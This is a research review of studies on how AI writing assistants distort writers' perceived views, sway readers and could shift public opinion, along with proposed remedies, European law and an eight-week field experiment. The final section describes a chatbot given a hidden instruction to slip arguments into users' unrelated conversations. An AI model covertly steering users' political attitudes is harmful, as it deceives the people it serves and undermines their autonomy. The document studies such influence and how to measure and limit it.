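Such differences carry information. According to Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), Sourati's team also had texts from people who had answered a questionnaire about their personal traits. The team inferred those traits less accurately from the texts after language models had edited them. This is consistent with the loss of accuracy among Röttger and colleagues' readers. An employer reading cover letters faces the same problem, because if nearly every applicant sounds confident and well educated, the employer can learn little about any of them from how they sound.

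### Trust and persuasion

In June 2026, Röttger and colleagues tested whether AI's effect on readers' impressions also changes what readers do. They used new readers and 400 pairs of paragraphs from the main study. Each pair contained a writer's own paragraph and an AI-assisted version, which the model had based on the writer's list of reasons. They chose the 200 pairs in which the AI had changed readers' ratings most and the 200 in which it had changed them least.

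First, 802 people played a trust game, a standard experiment in economics. For each of four paragraphs, a reader received 20 pence and decided how much to give to its author. The researchers told readers that the author would receive three times that amount and could return any share of it. Readers should therefore give more when they trust the author to return a fair share.

In the persuasion study, 7,996 readers each read five paragraphs on different subjects, one of them an unrelated text on a topic such as coral reefs. They stated their opinion on a political proposal before and after reading a paragraph, and the researchers measured how far they had moved towards the paragraph's position.

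| Advantage of AI-assisted over unaided paragraphs | Pairs with little distortion | All pairs | Pairs with strong distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money given to the author (of 20p) | 0.58p | 1.56p | 2.49p |
| Shift towards the paragraph's position (of 100 points) | not significant | 1.41 | 2.87 |

Readers trusted assisted writers more, and the assisted paragraphs persuaded them more. Both effects grew as the AI version further distorted the impression made by the writer's own version. When the two versions made much the same impression, the AI version was no more persuasive.

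Röttger and colleagues take this as a sign that the effects come specifically from distorting assistance, but the design allows a less troubling explanation. Distortion here is an average over 20 attributes, and the largest change in the main study was in informativeness. In many of the "strong distortion" pairs, a vague paragraph may therefore have become clear and informative, which would give readers good reason to find it more convincing, whatever they thought of its author. To show that a false impression of the writer persuades people, a study would have to change only that impression, for example by making a paragraph sound more confident without adding facts or making it clearer.

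The trust game also does not show that readers trusted the wrong people, because no author took part in it. The researchers paid readers a fixed return of one and a half times what they had given, so there was no author behaviour to compare with the readers' guesses.

The shifts in opinion are small, and readers answered right after reading and were not asked again later. But the comparison is demanding, because it measures what the AI version adds to the effect of a paragraph that already argues for the same side.

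### Readers who suspect a machine

Röttger and colleagues' readers had no particular reason to think of AI, but those in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (Møller, Romero and colleagues, 2025) did. In that study, 680 Americans in groups of five discussed three topics online for ten minutes each: cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. Some groups had no AI, and each of the others had one of four tools: a chatbot, suggested opening remarks, feedback on drafts, or suggested replies.

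People wrote longer comments with every tool, but they also gave more dislikes than the groups without AI. In the groups with the chatbot or the opening remarks, people found each other's comments less informative and of lower quality, the opposite of what the blind readers in Britain reported. Only the suggested replies were received somewhat better than unaided ones, and that result was weak. The tool offered agreeing, neutral and disagreeing replies. Of the replies people chose, 49% were agreeing and 21% were disagreeing. Suggested replies may therefore bring readers more agreement even when the tool offers both sides equally, though the experiment doesn't show how often people would have agreed without it.

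Suspicion could explain the contrast with the British readers. In the groups that had AI, participants thought about 38% to 44% of the others were using it, compared with 14% in the groups that didn't. In the first of the 2023 chat experiments, people thought worse of partners they suspected of using suggested replies. The difference in setting could also explain the contrast. Chatbot users averaged 29 words per comment instead of 19, and writing that reads well as a political paragraph may be tiresome in a ten-minute chat. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

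Readers on LinkedIn don't seem to avoid AI-assisted text. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) used a detection program to score 995,629 posts from 0 to 1 for signs of AI writing, and compared posts by the same author. A post that scored 0.1 higher received 1.5% more reactions and comments. A post that scored 1 would receive about 16% more than one that scored 0.

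AI-assisted posts were typically longer and had no links, and these two features accounted for most of their extra engagement. Requests such as "comment below" were also more common in these posts but explained only about 5% of the difference. People may also use AI for the posts they care about most, so the study can't show that AI caused the extra engagement. Engagement also doesn't measure trust, since it includes comments from people who are complaining.

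Some readers have to make a decision based on what they read. Abdulhai and colleagues examined reviews of papers for ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference that prohibits reviewers from generating reviews with AI. A detection program still classified 21% of the reviews as AI-generated. Among papers that had received one human review and one AI-generated review, the AI-generated reviews gave scores one point higher on average, and put less weight on clarity and significance and more on criteria such as reproducibility.

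Both reviews are of the same paper, so differences in paper quality can't explain the gap. But reviewers who break the rule may already be more lenient. If the model causes the gap, committees that compare papers by average score will favour papers whose reviewers used a model.

### How a small lean could spread

All these studies stop at a text's first readers. Tsirtsis and colleagues model what happens next, when a reader changes her mind a little, writes her own post and passes it through the same assistant. They adapted Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen's well-known model of social influence, which other researchers have tested against experiments and real data. The model represents each person's opinion on a topic as a number from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

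Each round has two steps. First, the AI edits what everyone writes:

expressed opinion = m × actual opinion + (1 − m) × neutral point

Here m is the share of the opinion that the edit preserves. The AI leaves an opinion at the neutral point unchanged and pulls all others towards that point. With a neutral point of 0.8, it makes most posts more favourable and only the most enthusiastic ones less favourable.

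Then everyone reads their neighbours, meaning the people in the network who influence them, and updates:

new opinion = stubbornness × starting opinion + (1 − stubbornness) × average of neighbours' expressed opinions

Stubbornness is the weight a person keeps putting on the opinion they started with. At 1, nobody would change their mind, and at 0, people would adopt the average of what they read.

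Suppose everyone starts at 0.5, has a stubbornness of 0.2 and uses an assistant that preserves 90% of each opinion and has a neutral point of 0.8. Without the assistant, opinions would stay at 0.5 because everyone would read opinions identical to their own. With it, the first posts express 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.53, a shift of 0.03 that few readers would notice. Each reader then moves to 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.53 = 0.524, and the assistant adjusts that new opinion in the next round of posts.

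| Round | Actual opinion | Opinion expressed after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.530 |
| 1 | 0.524 | 0.552 |
| 2 | 0.541 | 0.567 |
| 3 | 0.554 | 0.578 |
| Long run | 0.586 | 0.607 |

The first change in opinion is 0.024, and each later one is 0.72 times the one before. This is because the next edit preserves 90% of a change and readers pass on 80% of what they read (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72). The changes therefore shrink and add up to a fixed total, 0.024 / (1 − 0.72), or about 0.086. The population settles near 0.586, almost three times as far from its starting point as the first edit had moved a message. Tsirtsis and colleagues prove a general version of this result:

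long-run shift = first shift × (1 − stubbornness) / (stubbornness + (1 − stubbornness) × (1 − m))

In the example, the fraction is 0.8 / 0.28, or about 2.9. The formula holds if everyone is equally stubborn and exerts as much total influence as they receive, as in a network of friends who affect each other equally.

A small lean doesn't always grow. If stubbornness in the example were 0.5, the fraction would be 0.91, and the final shift of 0.027 would be slightly smaller than the first edit. The fraction also can't exceed (1 − stubbornness) / stubbornness, however light the edits. That limit is 4 for a stubbornness of 0.2. Whether a lean grows in the model depends mainly on how readily people give up their starting opinions, which the audit of the AI's edits doesn't measure.

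### The simulations and what they assume

Tsirtsis and colleagues made the network more realistic by using records of who followed whom among about 81,000 Twitter users. They also replaced the simple editing formula with curves fitted to the changes Gemma 3 12B made to real texts, and gave only some of the simulated users an assistant. In a typical run, stubbornness averaged 0.3 and 40% of users initially favoured the position.

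On abortion, the average opinion stayed "against" when nobody used the assistant. As the share of users with the assistant rose, the average became more favourable, which was the direction Gemma leaned. Opinion shifted more on topics where Gemma leaned more strongly. The shift was greatest when the two sides were almost equal in size and the AI favoured the smaller one. Simulations on Facebook and Google Plus networks gave similar results.

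When 60% of users had the assistant, the final shift in opinion was up to 8.9 times as large as the average change from editing everyone's starting opinion once. This is the highest ratio from many settings, and a ratio can be large even when the shift is modest. In the simplified model, a factor of 8.9 would require a stubbornness of about 0.1, which means that people give nine times as much weight to what they read as to their starting view.

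The University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* (2026) reports that researchers found such tools "can subtly steer public opinion". The study used real edits, but no person read the edited posts. The researchers simulated the public instead, and opinions move in their model because its equations make the simulated people average what they read.

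Some of the model's other assumptions probably exaggerate the effect. Simulated users with an assistant run every post on the topic through it and publish the result. Their readers take the edited opinion at face value, whereas people who suspect AI may discount it. No news event, newspaper or rival assistant pulls opinions the other way. The model also assumes that writers' own opinions don't respond to the text they have just published. The co-writing experiments suggest that they do, so this assumption probably understates the effect.

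The rounds also have no fixed length, so the model can't show whether such a shift would take a week or ten years. Röttger and colleagues' persuasion study covers one part of a round, the effect of one paragraph on a reader. Nobody has measured the next part in people, where the reader writes something slightly different as a result and influences someone else.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also tried a version in which people use the assistant less as their opinions become stronger. The average opinion moved further in the AI's direction despite the reduced use. A possible reason is that the assistant's edits make strong posts on both sides more emphatic, which helps keep the two sides apart, and fewer of those posts are edited in this version.

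### Further apart, or all in one direction?

Röttger and colleagues' readers saw writers as more extreme, which means that AI drafts pushed supporters and opponents of a proposal away from the middle. Tsirtsis and colleagues' audit found that edits pull both sides in the same direction. These findings are compatible, because an edit can do both at once. In an invented example, an assistant stretches every opinion's distance from the middle by a fifth and then adds a lean of 0.05:

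edited opinion = 0.5 + 1.2 × (original opinion − 0.5) + 0.05

A supporter at 0.70 then appears at 0.79, and an opponent at 0.30 appears at 0.31. The average distance from the middle grows from 0.20 to 0.24, so readers would judge the texts more extreme. The average opinion also rises, from 0.50 to 0.55, which the audit would record as a lean. Röttger and colleagues' measure of extremeness can't detect this lean because it treats moves away from the middle the same on both sides. The stretching doesn't show up in the audit's average, since the moves on opposite sides cancel out.

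The simple formula for the population leaves out the stretching because its m is always below 1, so the edit draws opinions together. In the worked case, an enthusiast at 0.9 would appear at 0.89. For the British writers, the change usually went the other way. The curves in the simulations don't have this restriction, so they are the better guide.

If people do average what they read, the change affects them differently depending on who their contacts are. In the invented example, someone whose contacts are half supporters and half opponents reads an average of 0.55 instead of 0.50, because the stretching cancels out and only the lean remains. Someone who hears only from supporters gets both effects and reads 0.79 instead of 0.70. Someone who hears only from opponents reads 0.31 instead of 0.30, because the lean and the stretching almost offset each other. The same assistant could therefore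 shift opinion in a mixed community and harden it in a community where most people already agree.

A third result seems to contradict both. In Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment, people who let a chatbot write most of an essay on money and happiness were more likely to end up with a neutral essay. The most likely explanation is that Röttger and colleagues always gave the model the writer's rating, reasons or paragraph, so it had a side to argue for. A chatbot given only the essay question has no position to follow, and on many questions a model's default is to set out both sides.

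The findings also differ in whether anyone agreed to the changes. The writers in Röttger and colleagues' study read each draft and could change or reject it, while the audit had no users. A consistent slant towards one side can spread only if people on the other side publish edited posts that weaken their own case. In the 2023 social media experiment, people accepted less text from an assistant that contradicted them, so some would probably reject such edits. Tsirtsis and colleagues call for a large study on an online platform, which could measure how often people publish these edits and whether their readers' opinions then change.

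## Attempts to limit the influence, 2025 and 2026

Most writers in Röttger and colleagues' main study disliked the idea of an assistant making their politics seem more extreme, yet they usually preferred AI drafts, which had that effect. If they were unaware of the effect, telling them about it would be an easy remedy, which the researchers tested in late 2025.

### Warning the writer

Another 669 writers followed the same steps as in the main study. Most of them also saw a pop-up message before editing the AI draft and again before choosing between the draft and their own paragraph, and had to acknowledge it each time. One group read about two unwelcome effects, that AI tends to make writers seem more extreme and less open to changing their views. A second group read about two welcome effects, clearer and more relevant writing. A third group read about all four, and a control group saw no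 message.

The messages made no measurable difference. The control group edited 23.1% of the drafts and preferred the AI version to their own in 57.8% of cases, and no other group differed significantly on either measure. With about 500 choices per group, the study would usually have detected a change in preference of nine or ten percentage points, but could have missed a smaller one.

Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance probably doesn't explain why people prefer AI drafts. That goes a little too far, because the warning described a general tendency and didn't point to anything in the draft on the screen. A writer could believe the warning, reread her draft, find nothing extreme and keep it. To spot the change, she would have to know how strangers would judge her from each version. The experiment shows that a general warning doesn't help, which agrees with the failed warnings in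 Williams-Ceci's experiments on attitudes, but it leaves open what writers would do if they could see the change in their own text.

### Describing the assistant's values

In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) tried a less direct warning. They had 73 Indians and 76 Americans each write two short texts on the kinds of topics Agarwal and colleagues had used, while GPT-4o suggested completions of up to ten words. Before writing, some participants saw a bar chart of "the AI's values", based on GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. According to the chart, family and work were very important to the AI and politics was not important at all.

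The researchers measured reliance as the share of the finished text that came from the assistant. They also scored how similar the texts were to other people's texts on the same topic, with a maximum score of 1.

| What participants did before writing | Text from the assistant | Similarity to others' texts |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the survey questions themselves (control group) | 36% | 0.53 |
| Saw the AI's values | 24% | 0.46 |
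| Answered the questions, then saw the AI's values | 30% | 0.58 |
| Answered the questions, then saw the AI's values next to their own | 32% | 0.60 |

The paper reports that seeing the AI's values reduced reliance by an average of 20%. This average covers all three groups that saw the chart, but the reduction was significant only in the group that saw it without answering the questions first. A test across all four groups found no significant difference in reliance (p = .127, meaning chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 13% of the time).

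Even the one significant result has another possible explanation. The control group answered the 15 questions before writing, while the group with the large reduction answered them afterwards. Answering the questions first may have tired the control group or made them impatient, so they accepted more suggestions. People who answered the questions and then saw the chart are the fairest comparison for the control group, and they didn't rely on suggestions significantly less. The analysis also counts two texts by the same person as independent observations, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

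The figures for similarity are also inconsistent. Texts became more varied in one group but more alike in the other two. The researchers tested only for a decrease in similarity, so they couldn't have found the increases significant.

Gao and colleagues compared the suggestions with the values on the chart and found that most were unrelated to those values. If the chart does work, then, it probably isn't by telling people which way the suggestions lean. It may instead have reminded people that a program's suggestions can reflect a point of view, or that the program has no information about their lives. In the group that relied least on the suggestions, 60% of the texts included personal details, such as a cornbread recipe that the women of a small town coveted, compared with 39% in the control group.

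Lower reliance doesn't necessarily mean less influence. Gao and colleagues didn't measure attitudes, and their measure counts only words that came from the assistant. It would miss the pattern in Bhat and colleagues' logs, where people typed more of their own words about topics the assistant had suggested. A remedy that makes people type more could therefore restore their style but still leave them making the arguments the assistant chose.

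### Asking the model to stop

Developers can change the drafts, which doesn't require users to notice anything. In a further study, from December 2025 to January 2026, Röttger and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the extremity that AI drafts add. Each of the 769 writers gave reasons for three opinions and received three drafts: an ordinary one, one from a model with an extra instruction, and one that a program selected from several candidates. Another 2,543 people rated the resulting texts without knowing which involved AI.

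The extra 113-word instruction told the model that AI assistance makes writers seem more extreme, that most writers dislike this, and that it should not distort the writer's position. On a 100-point scale, readers rated the writers 7.4 points more extreme with the ordinary draft than with their own paragraph, and 6.2 points more extreme with the instructed draft. The difference between the two drafts was not statistically significant (p = .08). The instruction may have helped slightly, but even if the whole difference was real, it removed only about a sixth of the increase in perceived extremity.

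Similarly, the models in Tsirtsis and colleagues' audit leaned despite instructions to keep the user's voice and meaning. Such instructions give the model a goal but no information about how readers will judge a particular sentence.

Removing an instruction can be more effective if that instruction causes the lean, as with Grok's guideline about "challenging mainstream narratives". The other guidelines that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested also affected Grok's claims. The one asking only for context and background made more of them neutral, while the one asking for scientific studies made fewer of them neutral. Testing is the only way to find out which instruction causes a lean.

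### Choosing the least distorting draft

Röttger and colleagues' second method was to generate several drafts and pick the one whose extremity readers would judge closest to the writer's. To predict these judgements, the researchers trained two scoring models on the ratings from their main study.

The first scoring model takes a finished paragraph and predicts where readers will place its writer's opinion, from 0 (strongly against the proposal) to 100 (strongly in favour). The second takes only the writer's list of reasons and predicts where readers would place the paragraph the writer would have written unaided. In ordinary use, the user does not write that paragraph, because they have asked the assistant to write one instead.

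The writing model then produces ten drafts, and the program calculates for each one:

added extremity = |predicted rating of draft − 50| − |predicted rating of writer's own paragraph − 50|

The vertical bars mean that only the distance from the middle of the scale counts. A positive result means the draft would make the writer seem more extreme, and a negative result means it would make her seem more moderate. The program multiplies the size of the result by 0.688 if it is positive or by 0.448 if it is negative. These weights reflect how many writers in the main study objected to each kind of change. The program then chooses the draft with the lowest score.

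As an invented example, suppose the second scoring model predicts that readers would place the writer's own paragraph at 70, which is 20 points from the middle.

| Draft | Predicted rating | Distance from the middle | Added extremity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 35 | +15 | 10.3 |
| B | 74 | 24 | +4 | 2.8 |
| C | 66 | 16 | −4 | 1.8 |

Drafts B and C miss by the same amount, but the program chooses C because more writers objected to seeming extreme than to seeming moderate.

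The method reduced the added extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4 (54.6%, calculated before rounding), even though the predictions were rough. On texts that the scoring models hadn't seen in training, the first model was off by 6 points on average and the second by 9. Errors of that size can lead to a poor choice for one writer, but they partly cancel out over hundreds of writers.

Writers preferred the selected drafts to their own paragraphs in 48.8% of cases, compared with 58.9% for ordinary drafts. The selection had also reduced changes that writers welcomed. The gains in clarity and in how confident the writers seemed each shrank by 27%, and the gain in how knowledgeable they seemed shrank by 17%.

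These side effects arise because readers' impressions are correlated. For example, "This policy might save some lives, depending on how it's run" sounds less extreme than "This policy will save lives," but also less confident and perhaps less clear. In Röttger and colleagues' data, perceived extremity correlated with confidence (0.60), clarity (0.52) and knowledge (0.28). The more strongly an impression correlated with extremity, the more it fell when the program selected for lower extremity.

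Röttger and colleagues see this as a trade-off that may be hard to resolve fully, and warn that developers have little incentive to offer drafts that users like less. But their program selected for only one quality, so it would have passed over a moderate, very clear draft if a duller one scored slightly better. A score that also rewarded clarity might keep more of what writers want, although a correlation of 0.52 limits how many clear, moderate drafts a model will produce by chance. The experiment shows how much this simple method reduces the drafts' appeal to users, and other methods may reduce it less.

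The formula also ignores which side of the middle a rating falls on. It scores a draft rated 30 as a perfect match for a writer at 70, since both are 20 points from 50. A draft based on the writer's reasons will seldom change sides, but Tsirtsis and colleagues found that edits to posts sometimes did. The formula would also miss a lean that makes one side milder and the other stronger, or treat half of it as an improvement. Comparing the two predicted ratings directly would catch both problems.

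### Writing first

Changing an assistant's design could also limit its influence. The assistant could stay hidden until the user has written something, so that everyone takes Naaman's precaution of writing down their own thoughts first.

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, tested the timing of chatbot help but not its effect on attitudes. They gave 393 people either 10 or 30 minutes to read a set of documents about a civic problem, some of them irrelevant or unreliable, and write an essay justifying a decision. They randomly assigned participants to have a chatbot for the first third of that time, the last third, the whole time or not at all.

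People given 30 minutes wrote better essays when they started on their own than when they had the chatbot from the start, while people given 10 minutes did better with the chatbot from the start. Those with 30 minutes and early access to the chatbot also remembered less of the documents. Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking hardly differed between the groups, so they were probably unaware of how the timing of access had affected their work.

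The essay scores mainly reflected how many sound arguments people drew from the documents. People who have worked out their own arguments may be harder to sway, but Zhi and colleagues didn't test this. The reversal under time pressure is also a problem for anyone building this into a product, since people often use suggested replies and drafts because they are in a hurry.

People who write their own answer first can still be influenced by AI. The writers in Röttger and colleagues' main study all wrote their own paragraph before seeing the AI draft, and they usually preferred the draft. Glickman and Sharot's participants also answered first, and their judgements of faces still moved towards the program's. Nobody in Röttger and colleagues' study saw the draft first, so writing first may have reduced the draft's appeal without removing it.

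Writing a reply before revising it with AI seems to make people feel that the text is theirs. *PeerPen* (2026) describes a tool for people who answer strangers' posts about mental health. Participants who wrote first and then revised with AI described the process as a collaboration. One said that seeing both versions together raised the question, "what would I rather say, in this situation?" Showing both versions could help people catch a change of meaning, but feeling that the text is theirs isn't evidence that they do. The writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed also felt in control.

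### Showing more than one option

Bhat and colleagues propose showing several completions instead of one, along with how each would change the surrounding text. They haven't tested the idea.

In the closest test, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) had people write essays on questions such as what students should learn at school (*Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*). Some wrote alone, some with one general assistant, and some with two assistants that had different roles. AI help improved the essays, and writers with two assistants produced a wider range of ideas as a group than writers with one.

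This is encouraging evidence against homogenisation, but the two assistants didn't take opposite sides. They also ran on different models, so the experiment can't show whether the extra variety came from the roles, the models or having a second source. A wider range of ideas among writers doesn't mean that each writer considered both sides.

Kumar and colleagues' other experiment did give people conflicting answers, in mathematics. Two simulated students, one careless with arithmetic and the other confused about concepts, disagreed about a problem the participant had just tried. Participants later solved 48% of similar problems on their own, compared with 42% of those who had no help. The difference wasn't significant, but the study had only about half the participants it needed. People who had a simulated tutor as well as the two students solved 65%. Disagreement between assistants may therefore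 help little unless something helps people work through it.

Some products and experiments have suggested both agreeing and disagreeing replies to messages. Google's Smart Reply adds a refusal when the leading replies all accept, but its engineers didn't report whether users then refused more often. Participants in a study by Møller and colleagues chose agreeing replies more often than disagreeing ones, but they may have wanted to agree. An opposing option gives people a choice even if few of them take it.

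Offering opposing options has drawbacks for inline completions that it doesn't have for a row of short replies. Two full sentences take longer to read than one and interrupt the writer's thinking twice. On factual questions, an opposing option may also be false.

### Moving suggestions and marking them

Bhat and colleagues also propose keeping inline completions for moments when it is clear where a sentence is going. Suggestions that could change the topic or the position would appear less often, in a sidebar the writer can check when she chooses. This design follows from their finding that grey text at the cursor interrupts people who have paused to think, but it too is untested. Showing fewer suggestions may not be enough. In an older study of photo captions, Arnold and colleagues hid about half of the suggested words, and the captions were almost as predictable as when all the suggestions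 were visible.

The form of the help may also matter. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, had 47 people write two texts about a short story by O. Henry, one with AI help and one without. People who saw a complete AI answer wrote texts that resembled it in vocabulary, structure and tone. Those who saw a bullet-point outline came significantly closer to it only in tone. But the complete answer came with an analytical task and the outline with a creative one, so the difference may come from the tasks. An outline also supplies ideas. Of the 37 participants who used the AI's text, 22 said it gave them direction and 10 said they took wording from it.

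Williams-Ceci has suggested that warnings might work better next to the suggestions. Welzel and Vincent built something similar, an editor with bars that update as the writer types to show how closely the draft resembles any AI text they have consulted. Four students tried it while thinking aloud. One tried to make the bars "go lower", and another saw one jump after pasting in AI text. A third noticed that the bars were low and concluded, "I could rely more on it".

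A test on four students without a control group can't show whether the panel reduces influence, and the last reaction shows how the panel could increase it. The bars also measure how closely a text resembles the assistant's, not which way it leans, so a writer could adopt every argument the assistant offers, reword them all and keep the bars low. A more informative alert would predict how readers will see the text, for example that strangers will probably find the draft more extreme than the writer's notes. Röttger and colleagues' scoring models make such predictions, but the researchers used them only to select drafts. Showing the predictions to writers would also test whether they keep distorted drafts because they can't see the distortion or because they don't mind it.

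### What European law covers

Developers have little commercial reason to adopt a remedy that makes their drafts less popular, so the law may have to require it. Tsirtsis and colleagues examined the European Union's AI Act and Digital Services Act and concluded that neither is likely to prevent the kind of lean they had measured.

The AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to document how they tested them and to tell other developers about the models' capabilities and limits. Tsirtsis and colleagues find it unclear whether companies must therefore test for a lean in edited text or disclose one. Companies have further duties for models whose training took more than 10^25 calculations, including assessing and reducing "systemic risks". The researchers doubt that a lean in users' texts would qualify, because the examples they draw from the Act concern illegal, false or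 discriminatory content. That reading is open to argument, since an introductory passage of the Act, which they quote in a footnote, also mentions harmful bias with risks to societies and threats to democratic values.

The Act sets stricter rules for high-risk systems, including those "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election". The word "intended" excludes ordinary writing assistants, even if they influence voters, because their purpose is to help with writing.

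Another provision requires organisations to disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. It exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility. Many AI-assisted articles would therefore need no label, and a platform would rarely have to label AI-polished posts that it merely hosts. A label would also omit the most important information, which is the direction in which AI moved the text.

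Article 5 of the AI Act, which Tsirtsis and colleagues don't discuss, bans certain subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban seems relevant to latent persuasion because it can apply even when distorting people's behaviour is an effect of the system and not its aim. However, it requires that people make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A small shift in what someone thinks of social media would hardly meet that condition.

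The Digital Services Act comes closer to addressing this influence. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce systemic risks, which explicitly include harm to civic discourse, elections and freedom of expression. They must also undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. Tsirtsis and colleagues think that biased editing could harm civic discourse, but that courts may not accept this until research shows it. The audits and data access could help produce that evidence if platforms cooperate, which the researchers doubt. The law covers platforms and search engines, so it could apply to an editing tool on LinkedIn or X, but probably not to the same tool in an email program or word processor.

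### A test before release

Regulators or companies could require a writing assistant to pass a test of its influence before release. The methods for such a test already exist, though no study has combined them all.

| Measure | Who or what takes part | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Lean | The finished product, without users | Equal numbers of texts from each side, before and after editing |
| Uptake | People using the assistant | How much they accept, edit and reject when it agrees with them and when it doesn't |
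| Change in text | People randomly assigned to the assistant, to a balanced version of it or to no assistant | The opinions that readers see in their texts, without knowing who had help |
| Change in attitude | The same three groups | Their answers weeks before writing and shortly afterwards |
| Persistence | The same three groups | Their answers again a month later |

The test for lean has to use the product with all its instructions in place, because a single guideline can change the result, as it did with Grok. The company would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model or the instructions. People should also rate a sample of the texts, because a classifier may misclassify a more polite tone as a different opinion.

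Low uptake shouldn't be enough to pass the test, because rejected suggestions can still influence what people write about. Measuring the change in text also requires a control group, because people writing on the same subject produce texts that resemble each other's and the AI's even without its help. In Welzel and Vincent's experiment, texts by people who hadn't seen the AI's suggestion scored 0.64 for similarity in meaning to it, against 0.68 for people who had. Without the 0.64 baseline, the 0.68 would look like strong evidence of influence. For suggested replies, the test should also record decisions, such as whether people agree to take a shift.

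To measure whether the effect lasts, the researchers would have to explain the experiment only after the last survey, because the explanation could undo the effect. Such a delay is easier to justify when the topic is school uniforms than when it is an upcoming election.

The test also needs a suitable rule for passing. "No significant effect" would be a bad one, because it rewards small studies. When two groups have n members each, the margin of error around the difference in their attitudes is roughly:

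margin = 1.96 × √(2 / n) standard deviations

With 100 people per group, the margin of error is 0.28 SD. A company testing that many people would probably find no significant effect even for an assistant as slanted as the ones in the 2023 social media experiment, which shifted attitudes by about 0.2 SD. A better rule would set a limit in advance, such as 0.1 SD, and pass the product only if the estimate plus its margin stays below the limit. If the measured shift were 0.05 SD, passing would require about 3,100 people per group. Also asking participants for their opinions beforehand would reduce that number to about 1,100 if their earlier and later answers had a correlation of 0.8.

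## A field experiment on covert persuasion, November 2026

In the attitude experiments described so far, researchers chose the topic and paid people to write about it. These experiments measure how a slanted assistant affects people who are writing about social media or fracking, but not how often people write about such topics with one in ordinary life. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into receiving a message and then accepting it, and a laboratory experiment guarantees that participants receive it.

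That difference matters more as models get better at the second step. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, 2026) found that AI systems changed people's minds more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did, even when the human experts had picked their issues and researched them in advance. Simon (*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, 2026) cautioned that this ability may be hard to turn into real-world influence. In mid-November, Tadepalli (*Where is all the AI persuasion?*, 2026) argued that there was no evidence of such influence outside studies. A week later, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026) reported an experiment that measured both steps in the same people.

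### A chatbot with a private instruction

The researchers built a chatbot with web search, voice input and other usual features, and invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. For four weeks, participants used it for tasks such as planning trips and looking up economic data, so that they would get used to it and learn to trust it. In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for another eight weeks, and paid them for every week in which they held at least ten conversations.

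A control group of 1,106 people kept the ordinary chatbot. The researchers gave the chatbot used by 1,422 others a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. The remaining 632 used the ordinary chatbot for the eight weeks, then had one conversation during the final survey with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds on the same policy.

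Velez and colleagues chose a basic income as the topic because few Americans have settled views on it and because the model could bring it up naturally in conversations about jobs, taxes or automation. In the hidden instruction, they told the model to add one or two sentences for or against the policy when a natural chance arose, at most once per conversation, and otherwise to leave the subject alone.

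The researchers expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the topic, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the daily news digest and some suggested conversation topics to the home page for all three groups. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen the chatbot mention a basic income at least once, and it did so in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

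### Small and large shifts in the same experiment

The researchers measured attitudes with three questions about a basic income and counted movement toward the chatbot's side as positive.

| | Covert arguments over eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in a hypothetical yes-or-no vote on $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
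| Median words about a basic income, per conversation that raised it | 54 | 212 |

The estimated effect of covert persuasion is an intent-to-treat effect and is barely distinguishable from zero, with a plausible range of 0 to 0.069 SD. It is statistically significant under the one-sided analysis that Velez and colleagues had registered, which tests only for shifts in the expected direction. Even the top of the range is about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Weekly surveys that included one of the three questions showed no significant shift in any week and no sign of one building up.

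The models could shift attitudes more than they did in the field experiment. In a separate test before the launch, a single open conversation about a basic income moved attitudes by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek V3.2, the chatbot's default model, and by 0.82 SD with Claude Sonnet 5, which participants could choose instead.

An obvious explanation for the small covert effect is that 40% of the group received no persuasion at all. If those people didn't move, the whole average shift came from the other 60%:

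effect among people who met the topic = 0.034 / 0.60 = 0.057 SD

Some mentions were too hedged to count as arguing the assigned side, so Velez and colleagues count only conversations with a real argument. The instruction raised the share of people who had at least one such conversation by 51 percentage points. They therefore divide by 0.51 instead, which gives a slightly higher figure, 0.068 SD.

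Either way, the people who received covert arguments moved far less than those who had an open conversation. If rare exposure explained the whole gap, they would have moved by 0.36 SD too, and the group average would have been about 0.51 × 0.36, or 0.18 SD. It was a fifth of that. So the tenfold gap is a factor of about two, because half the group received no real argument, multiplied by a factor of about five, because the rest moved so little.

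### Why exposed users moved so little

The covert messages were short and interrupted a conversation about something else. Someone who asks about a mortgage and reads two sentences on a basic income has no particular reason to think them over. The open conversation, by contrast, was entirely about a basic income and contained about four times as many words on it.

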